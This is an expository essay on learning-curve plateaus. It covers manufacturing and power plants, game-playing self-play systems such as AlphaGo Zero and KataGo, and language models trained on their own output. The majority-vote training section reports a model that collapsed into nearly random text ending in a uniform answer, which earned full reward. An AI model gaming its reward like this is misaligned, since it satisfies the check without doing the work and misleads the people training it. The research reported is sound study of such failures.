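The wartime production lines ran for only a few years, too short to show whether improvement would eventually have stopped. Longer records contain flat stretches, but not all of these are plateaus, meaning periods when further experience brings little or no gain. Four patterns can look alike on a chart of cost against years.

| Pattern | Cost against years | Cost against experience, on logarithmic axes |
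|---|---|---|
| Wright's law at constant output | Falls by a smaller percentage each year | Straight line |
| Plateau | Levels off | Levels off |
| Rising cost | Stops falling, then rises | Turns upward |
| Redesign | Jumps, then falls again | Jumps, then starts a new curve |

Plotting cost against experience on logarithmic axes usually reveals the first pattern. The others can still mislead, because stricter rules or forgetting can offset continued learning and keep costs level. Redesigns can also hide plateaus. For example, memory chip prices can keep falling from one generation to the next even though yield limits the savings within each.

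An early study of IBM shows how easily people mistake the first pattern for a plateau. In 1959 R. W. Conway and Andrew Schultz published a study of labour hours at IBM's factory in Endicott, New York. According to dos Reis, in *Manufacturing Progress Functions*, the study recommended planning for hours to level off after 12 months for manufactured parts and after 18 to 24 months for final assembly. But it counted hours per unit as level once they fell by only 2 to 3% within a month.

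Under Wright's law, the monthly fall in cost shrinks to between 2 and 3% even without a plateau. At constant output, cost falls by a fraction of about b/t in month t, where b is the law's exponent. With a learning rate of 20%, the monthly fall is between 2 and 3% from about month 11 to month 16. With a rate of 30%, which is more typical of assembly, it is in that range from about month 17 to month 26. The recommended dates are therefore close to what a power law with no plateau would give.

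Conway and Schultz found some real breaks in learning curves but never established their cause. Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, reports that progress on certain operations in their data slowed suddenly, while other operations kept improving at about the same rate until the data ended.

### A cost floor

The simplest formula for a plateau adds a constant to Wright's law:

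cost = floor + a × E^(−b)

Experience reduces only the second term. The floor might be the price of raw materials or, as in some models of random search, the cost of the cheapest possible process. Suppose the first unit costs 100, the floor is 20 and the learning rate on the remaining 80 is 20%. After ten doublings, the second term is 80 × 0.8^10, or 8.6, and a unit costs 28.6.

| Doublings of experience | Cost with a floor of 20 | Saving from the last doubling | Cost with no floor |
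|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 84 | 16% | 80 |
| 5 | 46 | 12% | 33 |
| 10 | 29 | 7% | 11 |
| 15 | 23 | 3% | 3.5 |
| 20 | 21 | 1% | 1.2 |

The next doubling cuts cost by the learning rate multiplied by (cost − floor)/cost, the share of cost that experience can still remove. In this example, cost falls to twice the floor after about six doublings, and the next doubling then saves only 10%.

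Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, argues that cost measured in energy must have a floor, because the laws of thermodynamics rule out any economic activity that uses no energy. His version of the formula multiplies the second term by e^(−h × t), where h is the rate of outside progress, so outside progress can't push cost below the floor either. While cost is far above the floor, the formula is indistinguishable from one without a floor. The argument is convincing that a floor exists, but it doesn't establish how high the floor is. It also doesn't set a minimum price in money, since energy itself can become cheaper.

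### Airframes

Asher doubted that airframe learning curves were straight on log-log axes, because curves with different learning rates, like those for labour and materials in Wright's data, do not sum to a single power law. He found learning rates of 13 to 24% in sheet-metal work, machining and materials processing, and of 25 to 31% in major and final assembly.

As production continues, the slowest-learning department makes up more of the total, so the saving from each doubling of cumulative output falls toward that department's learning rate but never below it. Differences in learning rates between departments therefore bend the curve but don't make it plateau. But dos Reis reports that Asher also found breaks in individual departments' curves at high output, and that these breaks were still visible in the total.

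Summaries of the study differ on where the curve bends. Colasuonno describes the fighter data as straight up to 300 aircraft, whereas dos Reis says the combined curve began to level off at about the 125th. A forecast that extended the line from the 100th aircraft to the 1,000th would be wrong by around 25%. A forecast that started from the 600th would have a negligible error because it would cover less than one doubling.

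Alchian saw no end to the decline in his wartime data, but he cautioned that it might stop at much larger outputs. Asher suggested that wartime curves looked straight because the industry was switching to mass production, and new methods kept lowering the minimum attainable cost, so factories never reached a plateau. This fits Ilzetzki's evidence that busy aircraft plants were adopting assembly lines, but testing it properly would require knowing when each plant changed its methods.

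Scheduling may also have straightened some curves. Companies often used a straight line to plan labour hours, and workers who could easily meet the schedule had little reason to beat it. Asher thought this effect was weaker than people supposed, because actual hours still departed from the line.

Curves can also be flat at the beginning. Johnstone describes an S-shaped curve that analysts have used since the 1940s, in which improvement is slow while a product is still in development, then speeds up, then slows again. One of those analysts, G. W. Carr, attributed the slow start to factories adding crews one after another as they increased output, with each crew starting with no practice.

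Earlier experience with similar products can have the same effect. The Stanford Research Institute proposed the formula cost = a × (E + B)^(−b), where E is the number of units produced so far and B is the earlier experience, expressed as an equivalent number of units. With a typical B of 4 and an exponent of 0.32, the doubling from 1 to 2 units lowers cost by only 6%, while the doubling from 64 to 128 lowers it by 19%. A flat stretch at the start of production is therefore poor evidence of a floor on cost.

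### Plants where machines set the pace

The best early evidence for true plateaus comes from plants where machines rather than workers largely determine the rate of production. In 1966 Nicholas Baloff published studies of such plants in industries including steel, glass, paper and electrical products. He divided each plant's history into a startup phase, in which productivity followed a power law in cumulative output, and a steady state, in which it varied around a constant level. Colasuonno reports that 20 of Baloff's 28 cases showed a sharp division between the two phases.

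In the other eight cases, productivity rose until the records ended. Baloff attributed this to short records, which is plausible but makes his theory hard to refute, because he could explain away any case of continued improvement like this. Slow improvement is also easy to miss. If a plant that has run for three years runs for one more at the same output, its experience grows by only a third. At a learning rate of 10%, its costs would fall by about 4%, which ordinary variation could hide. This matters less for the 20 cases if the change was as sharp as Baloff described.

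His model does not predict when the steady state will begin or how productive the plant will then be. Oil refineries show that machine-paced plants can also improve for years. Hirschmann found that one catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, ran at about 116% of its design capacity after a year and a half, and another ran at 125% after four years. Older units were still improving, though more slowly, and one he followed from year to year improved in steps.

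Colasuonno suggests that managers may cause plateaus by moving engineers to other work. If output is constant and engineers cut costs by 20% with each doubling of experience, they save 20% in the second year but only about 2% in the sixteenth. A company would reasonably move them to a newer product long before then, and the old product's cost would level off well above any physical minimum. Government contractors may keep the engineers in place because continued cost reductions can help them win the next contract. Colasuonno proposes comparing the dates of plateaus with the dates on which key staff moved, which would be a good way to distinguish plateaus caused by technical limits from those caused by management decisions.

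### Power plants and solar panels

Coal-fired power has a long enough history to show several limits on cost reduction. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) divides its cost in the United States from 1882 to 2006 into fuel, construction, and operation and maintenance. Between 1902 and 1970, the cost of a kilowatt-hour fell by 90%, or about 27 cents in 2006 prices. More than half of the fall came from improvements in thermal efficiency, the share of the energy in coal that a plant converts to electricity, which was below 3% in the earliest plants. Another quarter came from running plants closer to full capacity.

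Average efficiency levelled off at 32 to 34% around 1960 and stayed there for about fifty years. The steam cycle in a typical plant allows a maximum of about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment leave about 70% of that, or 32%. Hotter steam at higher pressure would raise the maximum, but with sharply diminishing returns.

However, some American plants reached 40% efficiency in the 1960s, and average efficiency kept rising in Europe and Japan, so a physical limit doesn't fully explain the American plateau. McNerney and colleagues suggest that it reflects a trade-off between fuel costs and the higher cost of building more efficient plants.

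Once power plants stopped becoming more efficient, the price of coal set a floor under the cost of electricity. This floor moves because coal prices have fluctuated for more than a century without a long-term trend. Fuel costs per kilowatt-hour rose by 70% between 1970 and 1974. From 1984, fuel and construction each accounted for roughly 45% of the total cost of electricity. With fuel at that share, eliminating every other cost would make electricity only about 55% cheaper.

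Plant construction costs fell until about 1970 and then doubled by 1987. Pollution controls explain part of the rise. Sulphur scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant, and cooling towers added about 6%. Plants also became smaller and took longer to build, but much of the increase remains unexplained. As with nuclear power in France, the later plants were cleaner or safer than the earlier ones, so their higher cost doesn't show that builders had stopped learning.

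The price of solar panels could be fairly close to a floor, even though panels use no fuel and their long price decline shows no obvious floor. Decades of rapid decline would give little warning of the slowdown. Suppose the floor is 10 cents per watt and the learning rate on the rest of the price is 24%. When panels cost $10 per watt, the next doubling of cumulative production would cut the price by 23.8%, almost the same as with no floor. The cut would be 18% at 38 cents, the price in 2019, and 12% at 20 cents.

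### What the samples leave out

Researchers rarely choose products at random, so their samples can't show how common plateaus are across industry. Lafond and colleagues, for example, kept only products that had clearly improved. Companies may also discontinue a product whose costs have stopped falling, especially if a rival product is still getting cheaper. Both kinds of selection make learning curves look more durable than they are.

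Short records have the same effect, because a curve with a floor can look straight at first. In the example with a floor of 20, a straight line on logarithmic axes fits the first 32 units to within about 3% but predicts a cost below 5 after twenty doublings.

Averages can also hide plateaus. Pueyo cites research by Donner and Hardy on individual learning, in which each person improved in abrupt shifts and only the average followed a smooth power law. Similarly, the total cost of a product with hundreds of parts could fall smoothly even if the cost of most parts did not change at any given time.

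*A New Learning Curve for Department of Defense Acquisition Programs* (Elshaw, 2021) examined a fairly broad sample of 169 items bought by the US military. A formula in which the learning rate declines as output grows fit their costs better than the standard curve, as more flexible formulas usually do with past data. The finding that declining learning rates were "present but not pervasive" is more informative. Few of the explanations Elshaw drew from theory helped account for which items had declining rates.

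Baloff found plateaus in a much higher proportion of cases, 20 of 28, but he studied individual plants with machine-paced processes. Military products usually involve more manual assembly, and many have short production runs. The two samples suggest that plateaus are common when a plant runs one machine-paced process for a long time, but are not a general feature of manufacturing.

### How improvement resumes

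When improvement continued past a limit, the recorded cause was usually a change in the process or the product. Conway and Schultz described an operation paced by a conveyor. Once the conveyor's speed was fixed, practice could not make the operation faster. Further savings came from redesigns that eliminated steps and from better quality, which left fewer faulty items to rework.

A long period of cost-cutting can make it harder for a firm to introduce a different product. Dos Reis summarizes a study of Ford's Model T by W. J. Abernathy and K. Wayne. The car became cheaper as Ford standardized it and increased production. Ford also bought more specialized machinery and gave workers narrower tasks. Its fixed costs rose, and it became less able to introduce a different car.

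Abernathy and Wayne found that some companies avoided this trap by changing their products regularly. IBM did this and accepted less efficient production. Other companies had one division keep cutting the cost of an established product while a separate division developed new ones.

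## Game-playing systems trained on their own games

Factories that learn from production also buy machines, hire engineers and copy their rivals, so their records rarely isolate the effect of experience. The training records of some game-playing programs come much closer. In self-play, a program trains on games against copies of itself, and its experience is the number of games it has played.

### The loop in AlphaGo Zero

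The AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to play Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, had learned partly from human experts' games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle of four steps:

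1. A neural network, which is a program with a great many adjustable numbers, takes in a position. It estimates how promising each move is and how likely the player is to win.
2. A search looks ahead from that position 1,600 times. It starts with the moves the network rates highly and shifts towards those that lead to good positions. The move it explores most is usually much better than the network's own first choice.
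3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates of moves come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates of winning come closer to the actual result.

The next search starts from better estimates and finds better moves, which the network learns in turn. If play became perfect, the search could find no better moves and the cycle would stop producing gains.

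AlphaGo Zero played its games in batches of 25,000. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it as the source of new games only if it won more than 55%. The firm in Muth's model also keeps a new process only if it beats the old one, but it tries processes at random, whereas each new network builds on the last.

Training used only the most recent 500,000 games, so the program retained most of its experience only through the network's weights. Earlier researchers had warned that such systems might oscillate or suddenly lose old skills, but Silver and colleagues report smooth progress.

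### Three days and forty days

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips against its opponent's 48. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted experts' moves more accurately than the self-taught program did, but was losing to it within a day.

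The second run started again from random play, with a network twice as deep, and produced 29 million games in about 40 days. The table shows the ratings from a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player should win about three quarters of the games.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
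| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which used a similar method but started from human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |

After 29 million games, search still added more than 2,000 points, so the network had learned only part of what search could find.

The gains slowed well before the end. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, describe long stretches of minimal improvement late in the training of both AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero. (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general program that learned chess and shogi, or Japanese chess, as well as Go.)

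One would expect some slowing from a factory with constant output. AlphaGo Zero averaged about 1.6 million games a day in its shorter training run and 0.7 million in its longer one. Unlike the self-playing program in the earlier calculation, it could not play faster as it improved, because the size of the network and the 1,600 simulations per move stayed fixed. At a steady pace, the last 20 days of a 40-day run double the program's experience, and so does the second day. If each doubling adds the same number of Elo points, the last 20 days add as many points as the second day.

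Network size also limits improvement. Neumann and Gros found that, on simpler games, a network of a given size eventually stops improving, and that the best use of a fixed amount of computing is to train a larger network and stop long before it reaches that limit. If the same pattern held for Go, DeepMind could have trained a stronger player with the same computing by using a network up to 100 times larger. This estimate is uncertain because Go is much more complex and DeepMind used a different type of network, but it is still a good reason not to treat the late flattening as the limit of what self-play could achieve in Go.

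### What an Elo rating measures

Elo ratings convert the gap between two players into a prediction. If one player is rated D points above another, the odds that the stronger one wins are

odds = 10^(D/400)

A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over AlphaGo Master implies odds of 6.6 to 1, or 87 wins in 100 games. It won 89 games in a 100-game match with longer thinking time.

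The same system can give each player a strength, so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Elo is then 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength. If a program gains c points each time its experience E grows tenfold, its strength is proportional to E^(c/400). A straight line on a plot of Elo against the logarithm of experience therefore means that strength is a power law in experience.

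Very large rating gaps are less meaningful than the formula suggests. KataGo, an open-source Go program, once had a network rated at about 13,227 on a scale where random play is 0. Taken literally, that means odds of about 10^33 to 1 in favor of the network beating a random player, which nobody could check. KataGo's developer, lightvector, explains in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* that such gaps are chains of smaller ones. A lead of 1,150 points means a chain of six steps, in which each player wins about three games in four against the next weaker player.

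Ratings also rely on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This never holds in rock-paper-scissors, so ratings cannot predict who will win.

### Computing power and strength

Simple games are useful for studying self-play because other programs can play them perfectly. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-type models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and set the rating of perfect play to 0.

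Each run followed a rough S-shape, from random play through rapid improvement to a plateau. The best achievable rating rose by about 500 points with each tenfold increase in computing, until play was practically perfect. Reaching that level on the 9×9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card. Widening the board by one cell multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven. Results from smaller boards accurately predicted those on larger ones.

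Jones notes that a player with twice its opponent's computing wins about two thirds of the games. The same would happen if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computing and the highest number won, because the player with twice the computing would make two thirds of the draws. This random-number game is very close to Muth's theory of random search, but its fit to the game results is only approximate. In it, strength is proportional to computing, which corresponds to 400 points per tenfold increase. At 500 points per tenfold increase, a player with twice the computing should win about 70% of games. Jones allows that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

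Neumann and Gros found slower gains than Jones did in Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players try to form a line of pieces. In both games, strength rose in proportion to computing to the power 0.55, so a system with twice its opponent's computing wins about 59% of games. The trend continued until play was practically perfect. They calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's data and do not know why it is so much higher. The cause may be the type of game, or that Jones's networks grew in depth as well as width.

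If computing stands in for experience and accumulates at a steady rate, applying the earlier formula r = 1 − 1/b to these exponents gives an r of about −0.8 for Connect Four and Pentago and 0.2 for Hex. Both values are below 1, where strength would grow exponentially, although the Hex exponent b is well above those of most industrial products.

Larger networks do not always play better. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that in checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the decline was not a result of reaching perfect play. Games of checkers and Oware converge on a fairly small set of endings, so a system that trains on its own games can see too many of them. The larger networks became more accurate on these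 endings and less accurate on the early positions that matter more.

The same study offers a reason why returns diminish. Across many games, a few positions occur very often and most are rare. The frequency of the nth most common position is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between 0.8 and 1.0. Networks reduced their errors most on the common positions, even though these were the hardest to solve by calculation. Further improvements then affect positions that come up less often. A theory first proposed for language models makes this idea precise, but it does not apply exactly here, because it predicts an exponent for network size of α − 1, which at these values would be zero or negative.

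### One run on three scales

Suppose a program gains 400 points with each tenfold increase in the number of games it has played, until it reaches perfect play. It plays first in half of its games, so two perfect players would each win 50%. The table shows one such run, and its last column shows how far the program's win rate against a perfect player falls below 50%.

| Games played | Elo (perfect play = 0) | Odds against the version at 1,000 games | Shortfall against perfect play, in percentage points |
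|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1,200 | 1 to 1 | 49.9 |
| 10,000 | −800 | 10 to 1 | 49.0 |
| 100,000 | −400 | 100 to 1 | 40.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 0 |

Returns diminish sharply when measured in Elo, since every 400 points take ten times as many games as the last. Each new game still improves the program's odds by as much as the one before, until the program reaches the ceiling. Judged by its results against a perfect player, the program seems to learn almost nothing from its first 10,000 games and then to improve suddenly.

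The run matches Wright's law if progress is measured by losses per win against the version at 1,000 games. That number halves with each doubling of experience, a learning rate of 50%, until it levels off at perfect play. On the same measure, the exponents for computing give learning rates of 32% per doubling of computing in Connect Four and Pentago and 59% in Hex. Losses per win are a reasonable counterpart to unit cost, but playing strength has no natural unit like a factory's dollars or hours, and other reasonable measures would give a different curve. The claim that self-play follows the same law as manufacturing therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, although the ceiling at perfect play does not.

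Measuring errors directly does not remove the problem. Neumann and Gros compared Connect Four networks' predictions with the result under perfect play and found that larger networks were more accurate. But in their earlier study, such errors were a poor predictor of how playing strength would rise.

### KataGo's public record

KataGo has a much longer history than DeepMind's runs. Volunteers supply the computing for its main public run, which began in November 2020. Its public training page has since recorded more than 73 million games from 1,271 contributors.

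A run this long needs very many new games to double its experience. When KataGo's total stood at 59.7 million games, volunteers were adding about 132,000 a week, so the next doubling would have taken almost nine years. By 73 million games, they were adding training positions more than five times as fast, which would shorten the next doubling to about two years. According to lightvector, Elo rises roughly with the logarithm of the amount of learning, so the extra computing meant KataGo could improve much faster, but it didn't make each game more instructive.

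People also changed how KataGo learned. Its third major run, which began in December 2019, overtook an earlier 19-day run in 12 to 14 days, which KataGo's published history attributes to improvements in the training method. After about five months, the newer run was more than 700 points stronger than the older one had been. Bigger networks bring a temporary disadvantage, much as a new product design does. When developers began training a network with 60 blocks of layers, it was not yet strong enough to justify the extra computation it needed compared with the existing 40-block network.

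KataGo's ratings come mainly from games between its own networks, which can share a weakness that none of them exploits. Outside researchers found such weaknesses. KataGo's record is one of pure self-play only until December 2022, when the main run began to include hand-written positions to correct one of them, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

### Why games suit self-play

A verifier judges whether an output is good, and the rules of a board game provide a perfect one. They determine who won without error and with almost no computation, however strong the players become. AlphaGo Zero also used the rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves, so its search never relied on an incorrect model of the game. Most work has no such rules for judging output, which is a central difficulty for self-play among language models.

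A bad move also wastes only a fraction of a second of computing, whereas a mistake in an aircraft factory wastes labour and materials. Because the opponent is a copy of the program, the two improve together, and each has a chance of winning at every stage. The results therefore remain informative, but a beginner who faced only champions would lose every game and have little evidence about which moves were better. As KataGo shows, the disadvantage is that the opponent has the same blind spots.

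The system improves its play in these conditions, but not its method of learning. Some of the largest gains came from changes that DeepMind's engineers made to the network design. They measured these gains by training four designs on the same self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a newer one added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about another 600. Between AlphaGo Zero's two training runs, an automatic procedure retuned the search settings using the network from the first run, so some of what the program had learned improved its search. But the engineers had chosen the procedure and the settings it could adjust, and AlphaGo Zero used the same learning algorithm throughout its 40 days of training.

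## Language models trained on their own output

A language model can generate its own practice material as easily as a Go program can play games, but for most of what it writes, no rules determine whether the result is good. In self-training, developers train a model on outputs it generated, usually after some selection. The results depend heavily on whether the outputs are selected and, if so, whether the selection relies on the model's own judgment or on an outside check such as an answer key.

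### No selection

If developers train each new model only on the previous one's output, quality declines from round to round. Researchers call this model collapse, and Shumailov and colleagues were among those who warned of it in 2024. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data. Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence in 10,000, and each model learns from 10,000 sentences written by its predecessor. The phrase has a 37% chance of not appearing in any one batch, and if it is missing, a model that only reproduces what it has seen cannot bring it back.

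This kind of collapse depends on discarding the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that it no longer occurs when developers add generated data to the real data instead of replacing them. A simple case shows why. Suppose a model estimates one average from a batch of data, then generates the next batch from its estimate, and each batch adds a random error with variance v. If every model learns only from the latest batch, the errors add up, and the variance after T rounds is T × v. If every model learns from all batches so far, the error in batch t moves the estimate by only 1/t as much, and the variance is

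v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²)

After 100 rounds, the variance is 100 × v in the first case and 1.63 × v in the second, where it never exceeds 1.65 × v. Keeping the old data therefore limits the damage, but it doesn't improve the model, because the variance never falls below v, the variance from the real data alone.

Researchers have mostly stopped arguing about whether collapse is inevitable. By 2025 they were asking how much real data is enough to prevent it, and how best to balance real and generated data. Practice without selection adds no information, so a learning curve would show no improvement from it.

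### The model as its own judge

Selection can help if recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much it helps. They had each model write 128 answers to every question, judge its own answers and discard those it rated poorly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. A version of Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, answered 53% of grade-school maths problems correctly. About 57% of its kept answers were correct, a gap of 4 percentage points. Training on the kept answers should raise the model's accuracy by roughly that amount.

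Larger models tended to remove a larger share of their errors in this way. With the same method of judging, the share rose from about zero for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 22% for the largest. The results also depended on the task. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every size, presumably because a model that has not learned a fact cannot recognize it either. On small sudoku puzzles, selection raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from 9% to 26%, but the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing.

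Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap was between 1.8 and 4.1 points in the first round and shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every size. Part of the two smaller models' first-round gain came only from learning to write answers in the required format. Gains that followed a power law would shrink more slowly. With a learning rate of 20% per doubling of rounds, the third round would still remove about 12% of the remaining errors, and the tenth about 3%.

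The models' answers also became less varied. After several rounds, a model was more likely to answer correctly on its first attempt, but it solved fewer questions than before when given many attempts at each. It had apparently settled on wrong answers to some questions. This loss did not occur when the researchers selected answers with an answer key, but it did when the 72-billion-parameter model judged the 7-billion-parameter model's answers. A better judge therefore does not prevent the loss if it still makes mistakes that training can reinforce.

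Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned the same idea into equations. Let s be the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers and v its uncertainty about the best answer it picks from several. They measure uncertainty by how improbable the answer is according to the model, so lower is better. Improvement depends on the difference between the two:

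ds/dt = −α × (k × (s − v) − c)

dv/dt = −β × (k × (s − v) − c)

Here t is the number of rounds, and k, c, α and β are constants. Because α is larger than β, ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones, so the difference between them shrinks and both improve more slowly. The solution approaches a limit exponentially, following the bounded curve that Jovanovic described for human learning.

An exponential curve fitted the uncertainty of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini over ten rounds well, explaining more than 90% of the variation. Accuracy rose considerably too.

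| Model | Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | MATH (competition problems) | 30.3% | 45.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 73.4% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% |

These scores are for the problems the models practised on, so they may overstate what the models learned. Several other curves could fit ten points on a smooth decline. The equations also imply, implausibly, that if two models start out equally good at selecting answers, the one that starts out worse at writing them ends up better. The evidence that improvement levels off is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it.

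Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 60%, this raised Phi-4-mini's score by 1.2 points and Llama's by 3.4. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 scored 91%, so its answers could add little to models that already reached 89%. Phi-4-mini's score rose by 0.1 points and Llama's fell by 0.8. It made little difference whether the outside answers came early or late.

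### Learning from attempts by majority vote

Reinforcement learning has become a central part of training language models. It takes smaller and more frequent steps than these rounds of selection:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, such as 16.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward, such as +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
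4. It then adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a right attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is −0.5. Subtracting that average from each reward gives the right attempts +1.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

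Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems without an answer key. Their program treated the most common answer among 32 attempts as correct. They tested the model on separate competition problems. Its peak accuracy was about double that of the original model and, on two of the training sets, matched the accuracy achieved by training with correct answers.

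On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The peak was about three quarters of the accuracy that training with correct answers eventually achieved. The model's reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. These answers earned full reward under majority voting because all the attempts agreed. The same collapse occurred with a second training set after more than two passes through the problems.

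Voting has a limit even before such a collapse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard argument for voting, which is that if independent attempts are each right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough number of them is almost certain to be right. With two possible answers and 15 attempts, the majority has a 79% chance of being right if each attempt has a 60% chance, but only a 21% chance if each has a 40% chance. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under idealized conditions, training on the vote drives the model towards whichever answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong. A model whose most common answer is right on 55% of problems would therefore reach about 55% accuracy, unless what it learned on some problems helped with others.

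Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. The first was to stop training at the peak, which they identified using correct answers to 1% of the problems. The second was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. The third was to have the original model vote once on every problem and keep those answers fixed throughout training. The third method did about as well as letting the improving model vote again at each step. This is evidence against strong recursive improvement in this setting, because the loop would depend on better judgements from the improved model, and these added little.

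Later experiments show that the problem is widespread. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested rewards based on majority votes and on the model's own confidence. Under prolonged training, every combination of model and subject ran into trouble except a maths-specialized model trained on maths. Even that model held up only with majority votes, and it collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for confidence. The damage varies. *Co-rewarding* (2025) finds that after a collapse under majority voting, models in its experiments mostly kept their reasoning structured and did about as well as before on other tasks, unlike the model that Shafayat and colleagues saw producing nearly random text. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when training without correct answers works, and notes that some reported gains may come from meaningless rewards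 or from test problems already in the training data.

### An outside check and a ceiling

Checking answers against an answer key, or by running code, removes the incentive to agree on wrong answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of how far training with such checks can go. Its experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems and automatically checked its answers against known ones. More computing meant more passes through the same problems. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the average share of correct attempts on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training.

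They fitted the scores with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the score after C GPU-hours of training, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. M is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second half.

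| Training run | M (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| More attempts per training step | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

The longest run used the settings in the third row. According to the formula, it reached about 98% of its possible gain, and another 100,000 GPU-hours would have added less than 2% more.

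Three repeated runs gave ceilings within 2 points of each other, so larger differences are probably real. Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a short trial could have led developers to choose the worse method. In early experiments, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. But once the researchers had combined all their improvements, undoing any single one mostly slowed training and barely changed the ceiling. No single component determines the ceiling, and it can rise without any change in the problems or the answer key.

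Researchers disagree about what models gain below the ceiling. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites evidence that reinforcement learning may mostly make a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, unless training encourages it to explore more widely. Khatri and colleagues cite an earlier study, ProRL, in which 16,000 GPU-hours of training reportedly taught a small model new solution strategies. If the first view is right, the ceiling depends largely on the model's earlier training, which would help explain why the larger model had a higher ceiling.

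The supply of problems is another limit. As a model improves, it gets more problems right on every attempt, and these teach it nothing. Khatri and colleagues found that dropping problems once the model solved them 90% of the time raised the ceiling on its performance. Self-play, in which the model writes both the problems and the solutions, offers a way to replace them. Shafayat and colleagues describe Absolute Zero, a 2025 system by Zhao and colleagues in which a model writes coding problems of suitable difficulty, solves them and learns from the results. A program checks the solutions by running the code, much as the rules of Go determine the winner.

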